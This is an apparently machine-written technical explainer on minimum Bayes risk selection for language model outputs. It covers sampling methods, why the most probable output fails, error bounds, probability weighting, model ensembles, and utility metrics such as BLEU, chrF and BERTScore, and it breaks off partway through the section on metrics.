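# Minimum Bayes risk selection with a learned utility function, and its use for making training data

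## Background on sampling, scoring and the most probable output

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection is a method for choosing one of several answers, called candidates, that a language model has produced for the same prompt. A program compares each candidate with the others using a utility function, which is a formula or a second model that rates how well one text matches another. It keeps the candidate with the highest average rating. The calculation uses no human-written answers. The method comes from speech recognition in the 1990s and reached machine translation in the early 2000s, where researchers usually call it MBR decoding. The selected candidate can go straight to the user, or into a training set to teach the model to give answers of that quality on the first attempt.

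Taking the output with the highest probability under the model is an obvious alternative, but it works much less well than it sounds. Understanding why requires some background on how language models produce text.

### From token probabilities to whole texts

A language model holds no list of possible answers. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

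P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and the last token is a marker that ends the text. Every factor is below 1, so the probability can only fall as the text gets longer. There are also too many possible texts to list and compare. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe.

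*Sampling* draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it, and repeats. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares each draw to throwing a dart blindly at a stick cut into pieces, one per token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. This procedure gives an exact draw from the distribution over whole texts, so an output with probability 0.03 appears in about 3 percent of runs. A batch of samples is therefore representative of the model's distribution, which MBR selection depends on.

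Plain sampling tends to pick implausible tokens in long texts. If such tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model conditions everything after it on that mistake. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing each token. A *temperature* below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. According to Aboulalaâ, sampling with temperature and top-p is the norm in conversational systems in 2026.

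*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so it involves no chance. The resulting text may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A, so its text has probability at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

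*Beam search* reduces that risk by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each one with every possible token and keeps the few results with the highest total probability. The number it keeps is the beam width, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that two to five is usually enough. Beam search was long the standard method in machine translation, but it has since disappeared from conversational systems, where its output tends to be bland and repetitive.

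### References, metrics and reference-free scorers

To judge which of two outputs is better, researchers traditionally score each with an automatic metric that compares it with a *reference*, an output that a person has written for the same prompt. BLEU, the best-known metric in translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. METEOR also matches words but, unlike BLEU, is well defined for single sentences. Speech recognition uses the word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate a transcript from the reference, divided by the length of the reference.

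A *reference-free scorer* is a model that reads the prompt and one output and rates the output without a human-written reference. In translation this is called quality estimation; in work on chat assistants the scorer is usually a reward model, trained on human judgements of which answers are better. The simplest way to use one is *best-of-N selection*, which draws N candidates, scores each on its own, and returns the one with the highest score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, list two advantages of best-of-N: it needs no further training of the language model, and it works even when only the model's outputs are accessible. MBR selection shares both advantages, but it scores each candidate by comparing it with the others.

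### Why the most probable output can be a poor choice

Suppose a model can give thirty-one different outputs to a question. Thirty are paraphrases of one good answer, each with probability 0.03. The other is odd, perhaps an empty reply or a copy of the question, and has probability 0.10. The good answer has a total probability of 30 × 0.03 = 0.90, so about nine in ten random samples would express it. But a search for the single most probable output always returns the odd one, because the good answer's probability is split among thirty wordings, each less probable than the odd output.

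In real translation models, the most probable output can be empty. Stahlberg and Byrne devised an exact search for a translation model's most probable output. A text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. When they translated 2,169 English sentences into German, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker, for 51.8 percent of them. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3 because it missed the most probable output for 57.7 percent of the sentences. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty in about a quarter of cases.

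Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the practice of choosing the most probable output, known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They argued that a translation model spreads its probability over so many outputs that the top one is close to arbitrary, and that its faults are poor evidence about the distribution as a whole. They therefore recommended looking at samples to find out what the model has learned.

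They did so for German, Sinhala and Nepali, translating to and from English. On sentences held out from the training data, samples resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search outputs resembled them less and were usually too short. The probability was also spread thinly over many translations. For each sentence they drew 1,000 samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On held-out sentences, these sums averaged between 16.4 and 57.8 percent of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On the separate test sets, which for Sinhala and Nepali came from a different domain, the averages were 6.9 to 9.1 percent for German and less than 1 percent for the other two languages. For Sinhala and Nepali, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than one test sentence in ten. Empty translations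 were also rare, and where one appeared at all, it did so about once in the 1,000 samples.

Single random samples were still worse translations than beam search output on average, scoring 22.4 METEOR on the test sets against 28.6. The best of 30 samples, picked using the human reference, scored 32.0, so the samples included good translations, but the difficulty was finding them without a reference. When Eikema and Aziz applied MBR selection to the same 30 samples, with METEOR as the utility function, the selected translations scored 28.8.

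That average is level with beam search, but the results varied by language pair and direction. MBR was clearly ahead when translating into Nepali and Sinhala (34.9 against 31.3, and 34.8 against 30.3), slightly behind when translating from them into English, and well behind between English and German. The experiment also used METEOR both to choose MBR's outputs and to score the results, which favours MBR. It is therefore better evidence that choosing the most probable output is a problem than that MBR solves it, at least with 30 samples and a metric that matches words.

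A third explanation is noise in the training data. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a little noise can make a bad output the most probable one, even for a perfectly trained model. This is more likely when there are many good outputs. Suppose some training examples have one of ten stock bad outputs in place of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, the noise must affect a third of the examples before a bad output becomes the most probable. But there may be 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and then a noise rate of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough.

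Their measurements fit this. They searched for the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, to each of 1,000 instructions, and 70.7 percent of these responses were empty. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent, and the empty responses were mostly to open-ended requests. Today's models are far larger, but the argument depends on the number of good wordings, not on the size of the model. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. When the model's own probabilities guided the search, widening the beam did not help at any width they tried.

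Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translations were nearly always fluent when the output length was fixed in advance, which rules out the empty output, though the computation needed for the search limited these translations to 12 tokens. They also describe a case where sampling fails, using 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. The most probable story has no mistakes, but a typical sample has ten. MBR selection inherits this problem because it can only choose among the sampled candidates, so it may find the story with the fewest mistakes but cannot produce a clean one if none was sampled.

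### Bayes risk, from speech recognition to neural models

In decision theory, the expected loss or *Bayes risk* of an action is its average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is to take the action with the lowest Bayes risk. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent, carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1, and getting soaked is a loss of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 1 and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the better choice is to take it, even though it will probably not rain.

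For text, the action is to return a particular output, and the loss measures how bad that output would be if some other text were the right one. In the example with thirty paraphrases, let the loss be 0 when two texts mean the same and 1 when they do not. The odd output then has an expected loss of 0.90 and each paraphrase has 0.10, so minimising expected loss selects a paraphrase. If the loss is 0 only for an exact match, it selects the odd output, which has an expected loss of 0.90 against 0.97 for each paraphrase. Taking the most probable output is thus a special case of minimising Bayes risk, with a loss that treats a near-perfect paraphrase and complete nonsense as equally wrong. Recent work usually describes the same method as maximising expected utility; the next section gives the formula.

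Speech researchers came to this approach because their systems returned the most probable sentence, while the standard measure counted wrong words. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that the most probable sentence does not always have the lowest expected word error, especially when error rates are high, and chose transcripts by expected word error instead. Goel and Byrne generalized the idea by using a loss function that matches the task's measure, and the title of their 2000 paper, *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, includes the name still used for the method.

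In 2004, Kumar and Byrne brought the method to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. For each Chinese sentence, an existing system produced its 1,000 most probable English translations, and the MBR step picked the one closest on average to all the others, weighted by their probabilities. They called this a consensus translation. They also showed how much the assessment of a translation depends on the loss function. Two translations in their paper differ mainly in that the first has "Guangdong exported", which makes it a sentence, while the second has "Guangdong's", which makes it only a long noun phrase. Both have a BLEU score of 26.4, but a loss that compares grammatical structure gives an error of 65.4 percent for the first and 92.3 percent for the second.

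Early attempts with neural translation models used the same method with lists from beam search, and needed very wide beams to work. Eikema and Aziz used random samples instead. This fits the theory better, because the average should cover everything the model might produce, weighted by probability, and a beam holds only high-probability texts. The samples serve as both the candidates and the *pseudo-references*, which stand in for the missing human reference.

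The older line of work continues in speech recognition. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) reports that MBR selection among 128 candidate transcripts cut a recogniser's word error rate to 5.42 percent, from 5.96 percent with greedy decoding. A separate language model supplied the probabilities used to weight the candidates. With the recogniser's own scores, neither MBR nor any of the other methods tested gave a significant gain, so the benefit of averaging over a distribution depends on how informative that distribution is.

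### Fine-tuning, preference pairs and DPO

Running MBR selection on every request takes a lot of compute, because each answer requires many samples and many comparisons. One alternative is to run it once over a set of prompts and train the model on the selected outputs.

The simplest form of such training is *supervised fine-tuning*. It uses a collection of prompts with desired outputs, and adjusts an existing model so that each token of those outputs becomes more probable. People have traditionally written the outputs, but the candidate that MBR selects can be used instead.

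Fine-tuning of this kind gives the model only examples to imitate. A *preference pair* consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, so it also shows the model what to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use such pairs, developers first train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to the starting model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

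Preferences usually come from human annotators, whose time is expensive. MBR selection scores every candidate, so a program can rank the whole batch without further scoring and take a preferred and a rejected output from the ranking without human annotation.

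## How the candidate with the highest expected utility is chosen

### The ideal rule and its two approximations

Most prompts have many good answers, and different people would write different ones. Let P_human(r | x) be the probability that a competent person, given the prompt x, would write the text r. The utility function u(h, r) rates candidate h on the assumption that r is the reference. The best candidate in a set H is then the one with the highest average utility over everything people might write:

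h* = argmax over h in H of Σ_r P_human(r | x) × u(h, r)

Here "argmax" means the h for which the expression is largest, and the sum runs over all possible texts. No program can compute this sum, because nobody knows P_human and there are too many possible texts.

MBR selection deals with the unknown human distribution by using the model's own distribution, P_model, in its place. As Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, note, this assumes that the model approximates the human distribution well. MBR selection then replaces the sum with an average over M texts r₁, …, r_M sampled from the model, which are the pseudo-references:

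ĥ = argmax over h in H of (1/M) × [u(h, r₁) + u(h, r₂) + … + u(h, r_M)]

This formula doesn't include probabilities because more probable texts already appear more often in the sample. Freitag and colleagues keep duplicates for the same reason.

Drawing more samples brings the average closer to the model's true expected utility, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the model and people. If the model assigns high probability to wrong answers, drawing more samples won't correct that.

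### The algorithm

The simplest version uses one set of samples as both candidates and pseudo-references:

1. Sample N outputs from the model for the same prompt, and keep any duplicates.
2. Compute the utility of each output against each of the others. If u(h, r) can differ from u(r, h), compute both.
3. Average each output's utilities over the other N − 1.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

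Some programs also compare each output with itself. This raises every average but doesn't change the ranking if every output gets the same score against itself. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N.

The other version draws K candidates and M pseudo-references separately, computes all K × M utilities, and returns the candidate with the highest average over the pseudo-references. This takes more sampling but allows different sampling settings for the two sets. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can help. The pseudo-references have to represent the model's distribution, so they should cover the whole range of what it might produce, while the candidates should come only from the good part of that range because one of them will be the answer.

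Their experiment on summarising news articles suggests that this matters. They drew 30 pseudo-references by plain sampling and 30 candidates at a temperature of 0.5. With BEER, a metric designed for translation, as the utility function, the selected summaries scored 46.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human summary, compared with 43.2 for beam search. In 2022, Wiher and colleagues used the same model, dataset and metric but found MBR selection worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think the results differ because Wiher and colleagues reused the pseudo-references as candidates, along with outputs from other decoding methods.

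### An example with five candidates

Suppose a model gives five answers, A to E, to one question, and the utility function is symmetric. The table lists the utility for each pair of answers and each answer's average utility over the other four.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
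| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.175 |

A wins because it resembles B, C and D more than they resemble each other. E comes last because it resembles none of them.

If the question were about the capital of Australia, and A to D were four ways of saying Sydney while E gave the correct answer, Canberra, the calculation would be the same and E would still be rejected. The averages measure agreement among the model's outputs, and agreement is evidence of correctness only if the model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers do. A later section describes real cases of shared error.

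E could win if the model produced it more often. With four copies of E, there are eight samples, and each copy has a utility of 1 with each of the other three. E's average is then (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 3) / 7 = 0.53, while A's falls to (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.41. If the program had removed duplicates first, A would still have won.

### Exact matches and majority voting

If only identical texts count as a match, a candidate's expected utility is its probability, so MBR selection amounts to finding the most probable output. A limited sample is often not enough to identify it. In the example above, all five answers differ, so each would score 0.

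Exact matching works much better when it applies only to a short final answer. *Self-consistency*, or majority voting, is a popular method for mathematics and other reasoning questions. The model writes out its reasoning several times, and a program extracts the final answers and returns the most frequent one. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR selection with a utility of 1 when two outputs end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an output is then the total probability of all outputs with its final answer, whatever their reasoning. If five of ten samples end in 42, three in 40 and two in 36, the estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program returns 42. It does so even if a single chain of reasoning that leads to 40 is more probable than any that leads to 42.

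This connection explains why self-consistency worked better with samples than with the outputs of beam search, and why it worked best with the sampling settings closest to plain sampling. Its developers observed both results but had no theory for them. If the votes are estimates of probabilities, the results make sense, because the frequencies in a plain sample are unbiased estimates and the contents of a beam are not. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that completely unadjusted sampling, which the developers had not tried, might do better still.

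MBR selection with a graded utility function also resembles range voting, an election in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins. The pseudo-references are the voters. Majority voting is the case in which each voter can give only 0 or 1.

### The selected candidate as a medoid

If a high utility means that two texts are close together, MBR selection finds the most central text in the sample. Statisticians call this the *medoid*, the member of a set with the smallest average distance to the other members. Unlike a mean, a medoid is always one of the data points, which makes it useful for text because there is no known way to average sentences. In the example, if distance is 1 minus utility, the average distance to the other answers is 0.425 for A and 0.825 for E.

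In their work on regularised best-of-N selection, Jinnai and colleagues state this more formally with the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest total distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by the amount of probability moved. A system that always returns the same text y has all its probability on y, so the only way to turn it into the distribution of the N samples is to move a share of 1/N to each. If the distance from y to a sample is the negative of the utility, the total is the negative of y's average utility. The candidate with the highest average utility is therefore the one closest to the sample as a whole.

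They also measured this on 1,000 instructions, with 128 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. The utility was the similarity between the responses' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They reduced the embeddings to their ten main dimensions and found a correlation of −0.85 between a response's distance from the centre and its average utility. A response's log probability was only weakly related to that distance, so a central response can be quite different from a probable one.

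The most central answer may also be a compromise that few people want. Suppose five of ten samples recommend the train, four recommend the bus, and one says that either would do. Let the utility be 0.8 between two answers with the same recommendation, 0.1 between train and bus, and 0.5 between the noncommittal answer and any other. Each train answer averages (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 9 = 0.46, so the noncommittal answer is chosen with 0.50. If its utility with the others were 0.3, a train answer would be chosen by 0.43 to 0.30. Giving more credit for partial similarity therefore makes selection favour the middle of the whole sample over the largest group of similar answers.

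Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, study tasks where people legitimately disagree, such as reviewing scientific papers. They rate how well each generated review fits each possible review score, rather than comparing it with other reviews, and average these ratings weighted by each score's probability. They also tried choosing the review whose lowest rating across the plausible scores was highest. This more cautious rule sometimes made the output worse by favouring generic text, and averaging tended to do better.

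### How far the estimate can be from the true value

With a finite sample, the averages are only estimates, and the wrong candidate may win by chance. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how often the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls far from its expected value. For one candidate and M independent pseudo-references, it gives

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Mε²)

With K candidates, the chance that at least one average is off by ε or more is at most K times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all candidates at once with probability 1 − δ:

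ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2M) )

For 32 candidates, 32 pseudo-references and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.33. The winner's average could be too high by ε and a better candidate's average too low by ε, so the winner's expected utility is only guaranteed to be within 0.67 of the best in the set, which is close to no guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same 32 samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, each candidate has 31 independent pseudo-references, and ε rises slightly to 0.34.

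The bound shrinks slowly as M grows. In the five-candidate example, A led B by 0.05. Guaranteeing with 95 percent confidence that a lead of this size is real requires an ε below 0.025, which takes about 4,240 pseudo-references. The number of candidates, K, affects the bound much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 32 pseudo-references, going from 32 to 1,024 candidates raises ε from 0.33 to 0.41.

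In practice the errors are usually much smaller, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for utilities that vary across the whole range from 0 to 1. If all utilities for a prompt lie within a range of 0.2, ε falls from 0.33 to 0.07. The candidates are also scored against the same pseudo-references, so an unusual pseudo-reference tends to lower all their averages together and often doesn't change their order.

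Experiments also show useful gains from small samples. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, translated 1,000 German sentences into English, using the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references. The BLEU score was 31.3 with 4 samples, 34.0 with 16, 35.4 with 32 and 35.8 with 256. Some of that improvement comes from having more candidates, so it does not measure estimation error alone.

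Hoeffding's inequality compares the estimate with the model's own expected utility. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, try to bound what people would lose. Their *regret* is the difference in expected utility between the ideal output and the selected one, with both averages taken over the human distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

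regret ≤ 3 × √( ln(1/δ) / n ) + (36/n) × √( d ln d ) + 2 × WD(P_human, P_model)

Here n is the number of samples, d is the number of dimensions in the embeddings behind the utility function, and WD is the Wasserstein distance. For large n, the part of the bound that depends on sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in the simpler bound, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The distance between people and the model does not shrink as n grows. A related result in the same paper adds another such term for errors in the utility function.

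The theorem describes the rate of improvement but gives no usable margin of error. With n = 32 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.92, and the second is 2.65 even for d = 4, the smallest value the theorem covers. Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the bound rules nothing out. With 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, it takes about 2,850 samples to bring the bound below 1, even for a model that matches people perfectly.

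The assumptions are also restrictive. The utility must be the inner product of two embeddings, one for each text, which excludes COMET and MetricX, two of the strongest trained metrics for translation. The proof also assumes that the selected candidate's estimated utility is at least as high as the ideal output's. This is certain only if the ideal output is among the candidates, so the bound does not cover cases where the model never sampled a good answer. Ichihara and colleagues tested the result in simulations with 10,000 artificial outputs, but not on real language tasks.

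### Sampling settings for candidates and pseudo-references

Temperature and other sampling settings change both the available candidates and the distribution that the pseudo-references represent. At a low temperature, the average estimates expected utility under a sharpened version of the model's distribution. Ichihara and colleagues show that adjusting the distribution adds a term to their bound, which depends on the distance between the original distribution and the adjusted one. The adjustment may still help when the sample is small, because it reduces the number of poor texts in the sample.

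Freitag and colleagues observed this trade-off when translating from English into German with up to 1,024 samples per sentence, using BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, as the utility function. Low temperatures gave the best BLEURT scores when there were few samples, since every candidate had to be reasonably good. Higher temperatures did better with many samples, because a few unusually good candidates made up for some bad ones.

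They also tested *epsilon sampling*, which removes every token with a probability below a fixed threshold ε, such as 0.02 (unrelated to the ε in the error bound). It addresses weaknesses in two more common methods. Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens whether the model is certain or not, and top-p sampling can keep many improbable tokens when the model is unsure. At one point in a translation, top-p sampling needed almost 400 tokens to reach a combined probability of 0.9. In another example, only five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability of 0.02 or more, but the rest together held 21.4 percent of the probability.

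Professional translators then marked the errors in the selected translations. The table shows the average penalty, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so lower is better.

| Method | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, epsilon 0.02, temperature 1 | 1.04 | 3.61 | 1.07 | 3.02 |
| MBR, top-k with k = 10 | 1.13 | 3.97 | 1.31 | 3.12 |
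| MBR, plain sampling | 1.16 | 4.12 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| MBR, top-p 0.9, temperature 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.09 | 1.22 | 3.57 |
| MBR, epsilon 0.02, temperature 2 | 1.26 | 4.40 | 1.25 | 3.38 |
| Beam search | 1.36 | 4.77 | 1.43 | 3.61 |

Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 came first for all four language pairs. Its lead was statistically significant except against top-k sampling with k = 10 for Chinese–English. Raising the temperature to 2 gave the highest BLEURT score for English–German, 79.6 against 78.6, but the translators found more errors. This is an early sign of metric bias, since BLEURT was also used to choose the translations.

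One of their examples shows how the threshold helps. In the German sentence, a security service is monitoring a curfew. In the translation selected with top-k sampling, a guard was watching over "the area", and in the one selected with top-p sampling, the guard was watching over "the premises". Both words had a probability below 0.02, so epsilon sampling could not produce them, and the translation selected with it kept the curfew.

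These experiments used the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, so they cannot show which of the two benefited. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, drew the two separately, with 100 of each per sentence for 1,000 sentences in four translation directions. To compare sources of candidates, they used the human reference to find the best candidate in each set. Epsilon sampling gave the highest COMET scores, 2.3 to 4.0 points above plain sampling. They then fixed the candidates and varied only the pseudo-references. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 came first in all four directions, 0.4 to 0.8 points above beam search, which came last. All the variants beat ordinary beam search decoding, though COMET was both the utility function and the measure of success.

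Ohashi and colleagues also asked why some pseudo-references work better than others. In theory, pseudo-references stand in for human references, so a real human reference should look like a typical member of the set. They represented each text by its utilities against the 100 candidates and measured how far the human reference was from its 25 nearest pseudo-references. The smaller this distance, the better the translations that MBR selected, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. Earlier researchers had proposed the total probability of the distinct samples as an explanation, but it correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.35) and in the wrong direction. Each correlation is based on just six sampling settings, so the exact values mean little. The relationship mostly disappeared when they measured the distance to all 100 pseudo-references, which suggests that a few odd ones do little harm if enough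 of the others resemble what a person would write.

### Weighting by the model's own probabilities

The standard method weights each distinct text by how often it appears in the sample. But a program that runs the model usually knows the exact probability of each text and could use that instead. Jinnai and colleagues call this *model-based MBR*. It removes duplicates from the pseudo-references and multiplies each utility by the probability of the pseudo-reference:

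ĥ = argmax over h in H of Σ P_model(r | x) × u(h, r), summed over the distinct pseudo-references r

In an illustration by Jinnai and colleagues, two texts appear twice each among five samples and a third appears once. The model's probabilities for them are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Counting gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which correctly gives the first text three times the weight of the second. Jinnai and colleagues prove that no other weights on the sampled texts come closer to the model's distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In this example, the divergence is 0.69 for the rescaled probabilities and 0.81 for counting.

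A closer match to the model's distribution does not always lead to a better choice. Long outputs rarely repeat, so removing duplicates changes little, and weighting the samples by probability then counts probability twice. A text that is ten times as probable as another is about ten times as likely to be sampled and gets ten times the weight when it is, so over many samples it has about a hundred times the influence. This pulls the selection back towards the most probable outputs, which tend to be too short.

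In experiments on translation from German and Russian into English, model-based MBR had a higher BLEU score than standard MBR in 43 of 56 combinations of language, sampling method and sample size. The gains tended to be largest with few samples, but model-based MBR was worse in 12 of the 14 combinations that used plain sampling. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, it reduced the average length of the selected summaries from 87 to 78 percent of the length of the human ones, and their quality scores fell. Multiplying each weight by a factor that grows with length brought the average back to 85 percent and raised the scores above those of standard MBR. The worst result was for restaurant descriptions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, where model-based weights without the length factor lowered the BLEU score from 22.3 to 16.1 with 64 samples.

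Length correction is useful here because the weights are biased towards short texts. Standard MBR doesn't seem to need it. When Bertsch and colleagues reweighted ordinary samples to favour longer texts, ROUGE-1 on news summaries fell from 47.7 to 44.3 under one scheme and barely changed under another. Without reweighting, the outputs were already roughly the right length.

### Averaging over several sets of model weights

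Better sampling and weighting can only improve the estimate of expected utility under one model. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption that this model is a good substitute for people. Many sets of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would fit the training data about equally well, but they can produce quite different outputs where data are scarce. Uncertainty-aware MBR therefore averages expected utility over several sets of weights as well as over pseudo-references.

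MBR selection can combine several models in three ways. The simplest is to pool the samples from all the models and run ordinary MBR selection on the pool. With four models and N samples from each, this takes (4N)² comparisons. The second compares outputs only within each model's own samples and then adds up the utilities of any output that several models produced, which takes 4N² comparisons. Both work with commercial models that return only text. The third averages the models' next-token probabilities at every step and samples from the result, so it needs access to those probabilities and all the models running together.

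Daheim and colleagues used a training method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight, which let them draw four versions of a model from a single training run. This takes less compute than training four models separately. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to translate from English into German and kept the total number of comparisons equal. A single model with the mean weights scored 19.7 BLEU, pooling four versions from one run scored 20.9, and pooling four separately trained models scored 21.2. On XSum, however, a single model with ordinary training had a higher ROUGE-1 score than any of the combinations. The less compute-intensive way of combining four separately trained models did raise a measure of factual consistency there, from 27.5 to 32.9.

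For translation models trained from scratch, four versions from one run were no better than a single model with the same number of comparisons, probably because the versions were too similar. Four separately trained models still helped, raising the score from 24.3 to 24.7 BLEU with sampled candidates and from 27.5 to 29.0 with candidates from beam search. Across the experiments, the gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more.

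The same method can combine unrelated models by pooling their samples. In German–English translation with ten samples from each model, a single prompted model scored 24.6 BLEU on average, and pooling raised this to 26.7 with two models and 29.1 with three. These comparisons did not use equal amounts of computation, since the number of utility calculations rose from 100 with one model to 400 with two and 900 with three.

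Daheim and colleagues also used expected utility to decide when a system should not answer. If even the winning candidate has a low average utility, the outputs disagree, and it may be better to pass the question to a person. In translation, this worked well with sampled outputs, even for a single model, and combining models improved it further. With candidates from beam search, the single model's averages were useless for this. Averaging expected utility over all candidates was a slightly better guide than the winner's score alone. For open-ended requests, a low average is harder to interpret because it may only mean that there are many different good answers.

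## Utility functions from word overlap to trained metrics

Most utility functions began as metrics for evaluating systems against human references, often to find out which of two systems was better overall. MBR selection is a harder use because a pseudo-reference may contain mistakes or even be unrelated to the prompt, and the metric has to rank many outputs for the same prompt, even when they differ only slightly. Only the ranking matters, so adding 10 to every utility or doubling them all wouldn't change the winner.

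Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, warn that a metric used as the utility function can fail in two ways. Its scores may be unreliable when the reference is poor, which makes the average over pseudo-references a poor predictor of how a candidate would compare with a human text. It may also overrate odd candidates of a kind its designers never tested.

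### Word and character overlap

BLEU starts from four precisions, p₁ to p₄: the shares of the candidate's sequences of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the reference. It multiplies their geometric mean by the brevity penalty, BP, which is below 1 if the candidate is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The formula suits whole test sets, but in a single sentence one of the shares is often zero, which makes the score zero. MBR programs therefore use a smoothed version. A common one adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total for sequences of two or more words.

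Suppose the reference is "the meeting was postponed until Friday". The candidate "the meeting was delayed until Friday" has smoothed shares of 5/6, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and a score of 0.49. The candidate "the meeting was not postponed until Friday" scores 0.50, so BLEU ranks the sentence with the opposite meaning slightly higher.

chrF compares sequences of characters, usually up to six, and combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate. It therefore gives partial credit for related forms such as "postpone" and "postponed". ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, concentrates on recall. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count single words and pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps.

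These metrics are fast and need no training, but they don't recognise paraphrases that use different words. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BLEU also lowers a candidate's score only slightly for swapping a long cause with a long effect, since most short word sequences stay the same.

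### Embedding similarity

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A pretrained language model called BERT turns each token of both texts into an embedding that depends on the words around it. The program then pairs each candidate token with the most similar token in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision P. Doing the same from the reference's side gives the recall R, and the final score is

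F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

"Foreign" and "imported" can now match. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more than common ones.

This calculation does not reflect which differences matter to people. In the example about the meeting, every word of the wrong candidate except "not" has an exact counterpart in the reference, so only one poor match out of seven reflects the reversed meaning.

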